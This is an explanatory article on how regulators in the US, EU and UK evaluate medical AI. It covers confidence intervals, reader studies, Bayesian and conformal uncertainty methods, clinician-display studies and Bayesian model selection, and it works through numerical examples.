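In the device draft, the FDA lists these plots among its methods for evaluating risk scores and says that software predicting the course of a disease may need such an analysis. It does not say how large a gap between predictions and outcomes is acceptable.

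### Doctor and software together

Most software of this kind advises a doctor, who can overrule it. Suppose that doctors working alone find 160 of the 200 cancers. If they acted on everything that either they or the software found, they would find between 178 and 200, depending on how many cancers both miss. They would also raise more false alarms. If they ignored the software, they would still find 160. The software's own sensitivity is therefore not enough to predict how well doctors will perform when they use it.

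To evaluate software that helps doctors interpret medical images, the FDA usually relies mainly on a *reader study*, in which doctors interpret the same scans with and without the software and the company compares the results. Using the same scans matters because one set of patients may be easier to diagnose than another. For more autonomous software, the agency may put more weight on how well the software performs on its own.

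A reader study has two sources of sampling error, since both the patients and the doctors are samples. If five doctors each read the same 200 scans, the study has 1,000 readings but only 200 patients and five doctors. An interval that treated the 1,000 readings as independent would be much too narrow. If all five doctors were leading specialists, the interval might also be a poor guide to performance at an average hospital.

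### An example from the FDA

The device draft includes a made-up public summary for software that screens heart recordings for "Disease X", and compares it with an older product:

| | New software | Older product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 87% (83% to 89%) | 82% (78% to 85%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 83% (81% to 85%) | 81% (79% to 84%) |
| Positive predictive value | 56% | 53% |

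The FDA describes the new software in this example as better on all three measures, but the numbers do not really support that for specificity. If the two products had separate test groups, the difference of two percentage points has an interval from roughly −1 to +5, so the older product may be just as good on that measure.

The positive predictive values have no intervals, although the same document calls for one with every estimate. The larger problem with the 56% value, which an interval would not have fixed, is that it depends on how common Disease X was among the test patients. Given the sensitivity and specificity, it implies that about one in five had the disease. In a screening programme where 2% of people had it, the positive predictive value would be about 9%, so a doctor who read the summary quickly could badly overestimate what a positive result means.

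The draft's acceptance criteria also use only confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. A manufacturer that preferred a posterior probability would have to argue for it using the FDA's separate guidance on Bayesian device trials.

Products that generate free text are even harder to evaluate, because there may be several acceptable answers and many ways to be wrong. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before they go on sale, and Taylor lists draft guidance on these devices among the agency's priorities.

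### Europe: accuracy without an interval

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires diagnostic and measuring devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose. The manufacturer must state the limits of accuracy, and software must perform repeatably and reliably. These rules apply to many kinds of device and do not mention training or test data or specify how to calculate the limits of accuracy. Which methods are acceptable therefore depends largely on the notified body and the technical standards it applies.

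The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include most medical software that a notified body must check. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. A robust system keeps working despite errors, faults or inconsistencies in its surroundings. Manufacturers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, which are much like the FDA's performance goals. The test data must represent the people the system will be used on, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it.

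The accuracy article does not require a confidence interval, so the lung cancer company could state a sensitivity of 89% without saying that the true value might be 84%. A notified body could still ask for the interval, and a good one probably would.

Technical standards may eventually fill this gap, but they are late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Partly because of these delays, the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now apply from August 2, 2028.

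The AI Act's requirements may never apply to medical devices in their present form. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device regulation. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps the original proposal. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association has an interest in the outcome because some of its members earn money from checking devices.

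### Britain: principles

The MHRA's main statement on testing is a set of ten principles of good machine-learning practice, issued in 2021 with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles call for test data independent of the training data, a sound reference standard, statistically sound test plans, and a focus on the performance of the human and the AI together. The MHRA does not appear to have published anything as statistically detailed as the FDA's device draft.

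Under the principles, manufacturers should consider uncertainty and variability in a device's inputs and outputs, in its patients and in the conditions of use. But the principles contain no recommendation to report a confidence interval, no suggested number of patients or hospitals, and no method for comparing a result with a performance goal. A British approved body could therefore ask the lung cancer company for the lower limit, or accept the 89%, without contradicting any of the ten principles.

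British and American officials are still working on rules for newer products. They discussed their plans for generative AI at an industry conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

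## Uncertainty about a single prediction

A doctor can't use a confidence interval for a model's sensitivity to decide whether to trust the prediction for one patient. In its draft guidance on AI for drugs, the FDA also asks the company to explain how it estimated "the uncertainty and confidence level of model predictions", because readers need that information to interpret the model's output.

The FDA suggests that repeatability or reproducibility studies may help assess uncertainty about a single prediction, but it does not prescribe a method. For the Drug A model, which predicts who can safely go home after a dose, a repeatability study might take a second blood sample from the same participant an hour later and run the model again. A reproducibility study might send the second sample to a different laboratory. If the predicted risk changes from 2% to 6%, nobody should use it to apply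 a 5% cut-off. But a model that gave every participant a risk of 2% would be perfectly repeatable, so the company also needs a way to detect predictions that are consistent but wrong.

### Noise and ignorance

Suppose the company trains five models instead of one and averages their predictions. For one participant, all five give a risk of 6%. For another, they give 2%, 3%, 4%, 9% and 12%, which also average 6%.

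The first participant's outcome is uncertain because about six in 100 people with these laboratory values have the reaction, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. Training the model on more patients won't reduce it, but a new measurement, such as a genetic test, might. The second participant's risk is itself uncertain, perhaps because the training data included few similar people. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, or ignorance about the model, and data on more such people should reduce it.

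For a yes-or-no outcome, the two parts add up:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Here *p* is one model's prediction and p̄ is the average of all five. The left side is the total uncertainty about whether the person will react. The first term on the right is noise, and the second is disagreement between the models.

The total is 0.0564 for both participants. Disagreement makes up less than 3% of it for the second participant and none of it for the first. Yet with a cut-off of 5%, the second participant would be sent home based on three of the five models' predictions, but not based on the other two. A company that reported only the total would hide the disagreement, which matters most for this decision.

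### Many models instead of one

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training finds one set of weights that fits the data. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over the weights instead. The developer chooses a prior for them, and the training data turn it into a posterior. To make a prediction, the computer averages over all the possible weights, giving more influence to the more probable ones:

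p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In this formula, *y* is the outcome, *x* is the patient's data, *w* is a set of model weights and *D* is the training data. If probable sets of weights give very different predictions for a patient, the prediction for that patient is uncertain.

Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a network with millions of weights, so developers approximate it. The simplest approximation is *Monte Carlo dropout*. The computer switches off a random selection of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this perhaps 50 times with different selections. The spread of the predictions measures the uncertainty. Dropout is popular because it is easy, but it tends to understate ignorance about the model, according to the review of methods in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026). The developer also chooses what share of the units to switch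 off, and a larger share will usually spread the predictions further without any new information about the patients.

The *Laplace approximation* starts from an ordinary trained network and assumes that the posterior is a bell curve around its weights. The curve is narrow for weights that the data determine precisely and wide for the others. Developers often apply the method only to the network's last layer, where it takes little computation.

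For a *deep ensemble*, the developer trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their predictions. The predictions tend to be similar for patients who resemble the training data and to differ for unusual ones, so the size of the differences is often a good measure of uncertainty. The method needs no explicit prior, and many statisticians would not call it Bayesian. Its main weakness is that networks trained on the same flawed records can all make the same mistake.

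A *Gaussian process* has a prior over the possible relationships between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. The developer chooses a formula, called a kernel, that sets how strongly two patients' outcomes are correlated, given how similar the patients are. Suppose a Gaussian process predicts how far a drug lowers blood pressure. Before any data, it predicts a fall of 10 mmHg for everyone, with a standard deviation of 8. Then the first patient's pressure falls by 18. For a similar patient, whose outcome has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the prediction becomes 10 + 0.9 × (18 − 10) = 17.2, and the standard deviation shrinks to 8 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 3.5. For a very different patient, with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is 10.8 and the standard deviation is still about 8.

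A Gaussian process gives wider intervals for patients unlike those in its data, provided the kernel measures similarity in the characteristics that affect the outcome. If the kernel compares patients only by age but the drug's effect depends on kidney function, the intervals will be too narrow for some patients. The exact calculation also becomes slow with large data sets.

### A cut-off from 99 patients

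*Conformal prediction* works with any finished model. It uses fresh cases to measure how wrong the model tends to be, then widens the model's answers accordingly. Suppose a model sorts skin lesions into moles, melanomas and other conditions, and the company wants its answers to include the truth for 90% of patients:

1. The company sets aside 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training.
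2. For each patient it calculates a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means a bad prediction.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.80, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 70% for a mole, 22% for melanoma and 8% for something else gets the list "mole or melanoma". A patient with a 95% probability of a mole gets only "mole". When the model predicts a number, such as blood pressure, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error is 12 mmHg, each patient gets an interval from 12 mmHg below the prediction to 12 mmHg above it.

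The general rule, as You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, state it, is to take the score with rank

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where *n* is the number of patients set aside, α is the error target, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 patients and a target of 10%, this gives 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The rule assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new patient is statistically no different from the 99, so every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. So the list contains the true diagnosis with probability of at least 90%. This guarantee needs no prior and holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a useless model produces long lists.

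The 90% is also an average over all the groups of 99 patients that the company might have drawn. With the particular 99 it did draw, the true coverage will usually be somewhere between 83% and 95%. With 999 patients, the range would be about 88% to 92%. To check the coverage, the company needs further test patients, since it has already used these to set the cut-off. (Researchers call the 99 patients the "calibration set", which is yet another use of that word.)

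### When 90% is only an average

Suppose the lists contain the true diagnosis for 93% of patients in nine-tenths of the population, and for 63% in the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, the stated level. Among 1,000 patients, the lists miss the true diagnosis for 100, and 37 of those are among the 100 people in the smaller group.

Real models can do much worse than this. A study by You and colleagues used first-day data from 106,488 intensive-care patients in 82 hospitals to predict who would die in hospital. It used different hospitals for training the models, setting the cut-offs and testing. One model, built from decision trees, had a coverage of 89.5% overall but 16.1% among the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so a model can get close to the target by answering "will survive" for almost everyone.

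The researchers then multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and reset the cut-offs. Coverage among patients who died rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by four instead, it fell to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the area under the ROC curve did not change because the patients' ranking was the same. A company could truthfully report overall coverage and the area under the curve for any of the three versions, and a reviewer could not tell from those two figures how much the versions differed in coverage among patients who died.

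A developer can set separate cut-offs for each outcome and each level of predicted risk. In the intensive-care data, this raised coverage to 90.8% among the patients who died, but the output was then "may survive or may die" for 63.7% of all patients. This suggests that the model could not predict a single outcome for most patients at the required level of reliability.

Separate cut-offs also need enough patients in every group. If a group has fewer than nine, the rule for 90% coverage cannot produce a cut-off, and every diagnosis goes on the list. This is a problem for rare diseases, which are often the dangerous ones. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on images of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the overall level for ordinary moles and below it for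 every other condition, including melanoma.

### At a new hospital

Exchangeability is least plausible when a model is used at a new hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and set the cut-off with 1,000 images. Coverage met its target for new images from the same clinics but fell short at two other clinics. It met the target there too once the researchers reset the cut-off with 1,000 images from those two clinics. A hospital that can collect 1,000 images with known diagnoses may therefore be able to correct the coverage, but it would have to do so before it could trust the stated figure.

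A change in how common each disease is can break the guarantee, even if the images look the same. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give an example from breast imaging. A model gives a probability of 70% to the category "probably benign" and 30% to a more suspicious one. Its developers trained it on cases of which 10% were in the suspicious category. At a clinic where the share is 40%, the correct probabilities for the same image would be 28% and 72%, making the suspicious category more likely.

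The worst published coverage figures come from *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a target of 90% coverage. On patients from the original data set, four models reached the target and the fifth covered 80.3%. On a demonstration sample of records from another source, coverage was between 20.6% and 24.7%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin to choose between the two possible answers. Coverage that low probably means that the two data sets contained different information about different kinds of people, so it is weak evidence about coverage at an ordinary new hospital.

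Coverage can also fail at individual hospitals without showing in the average. If coverage is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%. You et al. set separate cut-offs according to whether staff had recorded a particular measurement. For one of their models, this reduced the largest coverage error by 1.9 percentage points when they pooled the hospitals, but by an average of less than half a point within individual hospitals.

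### Testing the stated uncertainty

No medical experiment seems to have compared Bayesian networks, ensembles, Gaussian processes and conformal prediction on the same patients and then at new hospitals. Mehrtens and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks, one of them their own study of tissue images, in which the more elaborate methods did not consistently beat the confidence score of a single network.

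The broadest recent comparison uses engineering data, but there is no apparent reason to expect medical data to be easier. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles had an average coverage of 96% on data like their training data, and at least 92% on each of seven data sets. The conformal methods, one of which used a Gaussian process, had at least 94.6% coverage on each. When the researchers made the test data very different from the training data, coverage fell sharply, and every method that had to make a prediction for every case fell below its target.

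*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) used simulated data to compare how well ensemble disagreement and dropout tracked the size of a prediction's error. When the test cases differed strongly from the training cases, the correlation with error was 0.83 for ensemble disagreement and 0.45 for dropout. When they differed only mildly, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.42. The better method therefore depended on how unusual the new cases were, which a company often won't know in advance.

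The same experiment shows that a method can be called Bayesian and still misstate its uncertainty. Before correction, the dropout intervals had calibration errors of 0.104 and 0.130 in two of the simulations, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Conformal adjustment reduced these errors to 0.005 and 0.022.

Even an exact posterior can be wrong, because it depends on the prior and the model. For example, the reaction to Drug A may depend on an unmeasured gene whose carriers were rare in the earlier trials but are common in the next one. Training a Bayesian network on ten times as many patients from the earlier trials would narrow its intervals, but its predictions for the next trial would be just as wrong. If only 70% of a model's 90% intervals contain the true value in independent test patients, the intervals are too narrow, however the company derived them.

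Nobody can check the uncertainty of a single prediction, because a participant with a 2% risk either has the reaction or doesn't. A company can check only groups, and in a group of 100 patients, a measured coverage of 90% has a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 94%. Good calibration also isn't enough to make a model useful. Humpherys and Jones note that a model that gives every patient the population's average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who goes home.

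The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) proposes that reporting guidelines require standard checks of calibration, coverage and a model's ability to recognise unfamiliar data. It also proposes that regulators and clinicians set limits on uncertainty according to how much harm an error could cause, but the FDA's drug draft has no such limits.

### What the doctor sees

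Even a good uncertainty estimate is useless if the software discards it. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

Humpherys and Jones show what can happen when software displays only the most likely diagnosis. In their hypothetical example, a patient arrives with chest discomfort, and the model produces these probabilities:

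| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 20 |

A screen that showed only "reflux" would correctly name the most likely cause, but reflux patients have a risk of 0.1%, while this patient's risk is 5.6%, more than fifty times as high. The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are right and that nothing else about the patient changes the risk once the cause is known. The second assumption will often be wrong because, for example, older patients are more likely to die of the same condition. Still, the full list gives a doctor a reason to order more tests that "reflux" alone would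 not.

Software can show uncertainty as an interval, a list of possible diagnoses or a warning to check the case. *From Aleatoric to Epistemic* (2025) describes how imaging software can also colour the areas where its outline of a tumour is least reliable. Software can also withhold a prediction, which researchers call *abstention* or *selective prediction*. The developer chooses how uncertain a prediction must be before the software withholds it. A stricter limit should reduce errors among the predictions the software gives but leaves more cases to the doctor, so a company has to report both the error rate and the share of predictions withheld.

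The coverage guarantee does not apply separately to conformal lists with only one diagnosis, so these may be less safe than they look. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways software could reach 90% coverage when there are two possible diagnoses. It could give a single correct diagnosis for 80% of patients, both diagnoses for 10%, and a single wrong one for 10%. Or it could give both diagnoses for 90% and a single wrong one for 10%, in which case every single diagnosis is wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend methods that directly control the error rate among patients given a single diagnosis.

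Language models can also ask for missing information before they answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking from deferring to a clinician, and cites earlier work in which medical language models that diagnosed well did not necessarily abstain in the right cases.

### Effects on decisions

Lists of possible answers seem to help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people did tasks more accurately with lists produced by conformal prediction, but the participants were not clinicians. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports that such lists improved the diagnostic accuracy of cardiologists reading heart recordings. The gains were particularly large in complex cases, at about half a standard deviation, and among cardiologists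 with less than ten years of experience, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

The evidence for displaying probabilities is more mixed. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) randomised 31 pharmacists to one of two versions of a tool that checks whether a bottle contains the right pills. Thirty completed the experiment. Both versions showed which features of the pills matched, and one also showed a histogram of 50 predictions from a dropout network. The researchers chose the images so that the tool gave wrong advice in 21% of cases, far more often than it normally would.

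When the tool wrongly approved a bottle, pharmacists who saw the histogram caught the mistake 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for those with the plain tool. The researchers present this as a safeguard against bad advice, but the difference could easily be chance, because 15 pharmacists in each group judged only two such bottles, and the histogram group made 25 correct decisions out of 30 compared with 23. Over all the bottles, pharmacists were right 93.1% of the time with the histogram, 94.2% with the plain tool and 91.3% with no tool. The histogram also made them more likely to reject bottles that the tool had correctly approved.

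Abstention has a less obvious danger. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. The patients had trouble breathing because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these. Each clinician handled three cases alone and six with a model, which either showed all its predictions or withheld those likely to be wrong with the message that it "defers to you". These are the results for the diagnoses on which the model was usually wrong:

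| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the condition but went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many patients who needed treatment as when they saw those predictions. They may have taken a withheld prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not such a sign. The effect was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

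The researchers also made abstention work better than it would in a hospital. They used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, whereas real software would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates and would sometimes be confidently wrong. In this study, 42% of the patients who needed treatment would have missed it. A company that skipped the trial and assumed that doctors do as well on the withheld cases as they do without a model would have predicted 31%. This difference supports the FDA's request in the drug draft to evaluate the doctor and the model together.

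Doctors' opinions of a display are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased areas on spine scans. When they also saw where the model was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Higher trust and faster reviews are improvements only if the physicians still caught the bad outlines. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain a model was. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the model appeared highly certain.

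FDA scientists are also researching these problems, though their work is not regulatory guidance. The FDA's *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a programme at the device centre to measure the uncertainty in a model's output, show it to users where appropriate and study how it affects them. The programme includes uncertainty in the reference standard, for example when experts disagree about a diagnosis. The scientists hope to give the agency's reviewers a way to check whether a device's stated uncertainty is well calibrated.

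## Bayesian reasons for choosing a model, compared with independent testing

Formal Bayesian methods can give a company good reasons for choosing a model before anyone tests it on new patients. Statisticians compare rival models on the existing data and check whether those data look like what the chosen model predicts. The results are only weak evidence that the model will work at another hospital.

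### The marginal likelihood

In the ten-patient trial described earlier, five patients responded. Suppose that one model fixes the response rate at 20%, while a more flexible one treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The *marginal likelihood* of a model M is the probability that it gives to the observed data D, averaged over its prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

θ stands for the unknown quantities in the model, in this case the response rate. The *Bayes factor* is one model's marginal likelihood divided by another's. Multiplying the prior odds between the two models by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

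The fixed model gives five responders a probability of 0.026. The flexible model gives every number of responders from zero to ten the same probability, 1/11 or 0.091, so the Bayes factor favours the flexible model by 3.4 to 1. If only two patients had responded, the probability under the fixed model would have been 0.302, and the Bayes factor would have favoured the fixed model by 3.3 to 1.

The case with two responders shows why the marginal likelihood penalises needless complexity without a separate penalty for extra parameters. The flexible model allows a rate of 20%, so its best fit to two responders is the same as the fixed model's. But a model's probabilities for all possible results must add up to one, and the flexible model spreads most of its probability over results that did not happen.

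A Bayes factor only compares models with each other. Suppose nine of the ten patients had responded, and the only models compared were response rates of 20% and 40%. The Bayes factor would favour 40% by 384 to 1, but both models would almost certainly be wrong, because even a drug that helps 40% of patients would produce nine or more responders in fewer than two such trials in 1,000.

### One marker, several Bayes factors

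Suppose the developers of the Drug A model are deciding whether to include a blood marker. The marker's estimated coefficient is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.012. To calculate a Bayes factor, the developers also need a prior for the coefficient. If they use a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of τ standard errors, the Bayes factor for including the marker is

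BF = exp(½ × 2.5² × τ² / (1 + τ²)) / √(1 + τ²)

| Prior standard deviation (τ) | Bayes factor | Probability that the marker belongs, from even odds | Estimated coefficient if included, in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.4 to 1 for including | 77% | 1.25 |
| 2.3 | 5.5 to 1 for including | 85% | 2.10 |
| 100 | 4.4 to 1 for leaving out | 19% | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 44 to 1 for leaving out | 2% | 2.50 |

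The data are the same in every row. No prior of this kind can give more than 5.5 to 1 in favour of the marker, but a wide enough one can give arbitrarily high odds against it. The Bayes factor changes tenfold between the last two rows, while the estimate stays the same. This is a version of Lindley's paradox, which *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) cites as the well-known example of the problem.

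People often choose a very wide prior because it looks neutral. That is usually harmless for estimating a coefficient, but not for a Bayes factor. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.2, so each extra unit of the marker multiplies the odds of a reaction by 1.65. A prior standard deviation of 100 standard errors then implies an even chance that one unit multiplies or divides the odds by more than 700,000. The Bayes factor goes against the marker mainly because of this prior, which no doctor believes.

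A *prior predictive check* can catch this. Before looking at the outcomes, the developers draw coefficients from the prior and simulate patients. For a patient whose marker level is one unit above average, and whose risk would be 5% at the average level, about 82% of draws from the wide prior give a risk below 1% or above 99%, which any doctor would recognise as wrong. Once the developers have discarded such priors, the Bayes factor is fairly stable. It favours including the marker by between 3.4 and 5.5 to 1 for any prior standard deviation between 1 and 5 standard errors.

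### Averaging instead of choosing

The developers can also keep both models and weight their predictions by the models' posterior probabilities, which is called *model averaging*. This is sensible when neither model is clearly better, since picking one would hide the uncertainty about which is right. But the weights are calculated from the marginal likelihood, so they depend on the prior too.

For example, the model without the marker might give a 4% risk for a participant whose marker level is 1.5 units above average. With the prior standard deviation of 1, the model with the marker gives 5.8% and has 77% of the weight, so the weighted average is 5.4%. With the standard deviation of 100, the model with the marker gives 8.4% but has only 19% of the weight, so the average is 4.8%. If the company sends home everyone with a risk under 5%, this participant stays overnight under the first prior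 and goes home under the second.

### Predicting each patient from the others

*Leave-one-out cross-validation* depends much less on a vague prior. The computer fits the model to every patient except one, records the probability that it gives to that patient's actual outcome, and repeats this for everyone. The score is the sum of the logarithms:

LOO = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Here yᵢ is patient *i*'s outcome and y₋ᵢ is everyone else's. The developers want to know the model's expected score on new patients, but that depends on the unknown process that generated the data. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) explains that scoring the model on the patients used to fit it would overestimate that score. The method therefore leaves each patient out in turn.

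In a large data set, including the marker would raise the leave-one-out score by about 2.1, whether the prior standard deviation was 100 or 1,000. But the standard error of that difference is about 2.5, so the score is also not enough to decide whether to include the marker.

The marginal likelihood is also a kind of cross-validation. Fong and Holmes proved that its logarithm equals the sum of the average scores from leaving out one patient, two patients, and so on up to all of them, which covers every possible split of the data into training and test sets. Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, similarly showed that the same quantity is an average of leave-one-out scores over all subsets of the data. So a Bayesian can fairly reply to a critic that the marginal likelihood already measures how well a model predicts held-out data.

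Some of those predictions use little or no training data. When every patient is left out, the model must predict them all from the prior alone, and *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) concedes that a validation set as large as the whole data set seems a bit odd. A tenth of the terms in the sum use, on average, less than 5% of the data for training. With so little training data, a vague prior makes the predictions worse.

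Fong and Holmes suggest training the model on part of the data, such as 10% or 50%, before starting to score it. They tried this on 100 simulated points scattered around a sloping straight line, comparing a flat line, a sloping line and a curve. With a prior variance of 0.1 for the slope, the marginal likelihood was about 26 times higher for the sloping line than for the flat one. With a variance of 10,000, it was about 7 times higher for the flat line, which was the wrong model. The adjusted score was highest for the sloping line under every prior they tried.

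### Does the fitted model resemble the data?

A *posterior predictive check* tests a model without comparing it to a rival. The developers simulate data sets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. Suppose the 1,000 participants in the Drug A data came from four hospitals, 250 from each, and 30 of the 50 reactions happened at one hospital. A model that ignored hospitals would reproduce such a cluster in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated data sets, so the developers would know that it was missing something. The check would also have shown that the 40% response rate, which beat its rival by 384 to 1, fit the data poorly.

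Passing this check is less informative than failing it, because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it. A model that had memorised its training data would reproduce them closely and pass.

Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) describe Bayesian analysis as a repeated process of building, fitting, checking and expanding a model. This is good scientific practice, but it makes the final model's good fit weaker evidence for the model. If developers keep changing a model until it passes every check, some of the changes may have fitted chance patterns in the data. They can repeat the process as often as they like on development data, provided they finish before seeing the test data or the trial's results.

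### Two separate requests from the FDA

In its AI draft, the FDA includes "a rationale for choosing the specific modeling approach" in the list of things to describe about the model. In a separate list, on evaluating the finished model, the FDA asks how well its predictions agree with observed data, and says these data should be independent of the development data.

It is fairly safe to infer from the draft's structure that a good rationale for choosing a model can't replace an independent test, although the draft does not state this. A Bayes factor or leave-one-out score that helps developers choose between models serves the same purpose as tuning data, so under the draft's definitions it is part of development.

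The FDA asks for these items "as applicable" and in proportion to the model risk, and it allows overlap between development and test data if the company justifies it. A company with a low-risk model might persuade reviewers to accept cross-validation. This would be much harder for the Drug A model, because that model alone determines which patients go home.

Trials usually don't set aside some patients' data as a separate test set for the model that estimates the average treatment effect. In its Bayesian draft, the FDA instead expects the company to specify and justify the model in the trial's protocol, and afterwards to report how the model's predictions compare with the observed data and whether the data conflict with the prior. The FDA also asks for diagnostics of the assumptions behind the likelihood.

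The computation needs its own checks, because most Bayesian analyses approximate the posterior by random sampling, which can miss part of it. The FDA's draft cites a 2020 paper on Bayesian workflow by Andrew Gelman and colleagues on this subject. For complex models, the FDA says it can be necessary to test the computation on simulated data before making the final choice of model. Passing these checks doesn't show that a model is good, but models can't be compared reliably if their posteriors were computed incorrectly.

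### Where the choice of model matters more

*Pharmacometrics* is the modelling of how the body absorbs and removes a drug, and how the amount in the body relates to the drug's effects. Its models often have to predict something that nobody has observed yet. A company choosing a first dose for children may have plenty of data from adults but none from children. It then can't test the model's predictions for children, so the reasons for choosing the model matter more.

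Some reasons for choosing a model come from biology. Developers know roughly how body weight and kidney function affect the removal of many drugs, and a model that contradicts this is suspect however well it fits. For the remaining choices, they often use statistical criteria, which can disagree. A marker whose estimated effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero improves the usual measure of fit (minus twice the log-likelihood) by about 6.25. A common procedure adds characteristics that improve fit by at least 3.84, the 5% significance level, and then removes those that don't reach 6.63, the 1% level, so it would add this marker and then remove it. The Bayesian information criterion, a rough approximation to the marginal likelihood, requires an improvement of at least the logarithm of the sample size. The marker would meet that requirement with 200 participants (5.3) but not with 1,000 (6.9).

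Pharmacometricians therefore also check the model's predictions. In a *visual predictive check*, they simulate many patients and plot the range of simulated drug levels over time against the measured ones. If the model matches the average but misses the highest levels, it may be a poor basis for judging a toxic dose. The international guideline ICH M15 adds the questions about context of use and model risk described earlier.

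The DINAMO study of children with type 2 diabetes shows how such a model can be used in a trial. Company statisticians described it at the EMA's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), whose report does not give the agency's official position. They feared that the trial would have too few participants, so they planned a supplementary Bayesian analysis. To help build a prior for the children, they used a model of how adults' responses varied with exposure to the drug, adjusted for characteristics such as body weight. One component of the prior reduced the reliance on adult data if the children's results were different, and the statisticians limited the prior's influence so that it would not overwhelm the data from the small trial.

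Workshop participants asked how the analysis handled differences in how the disease progresses, particularly since adults and children responded differently to placebo. They also acknowledged that the models might not have fully captured some assumptions. A Bayes factor calculated from adult data could not have revealed this. DINAMO did at least collect new data from children, which could contradict the model's predictions.

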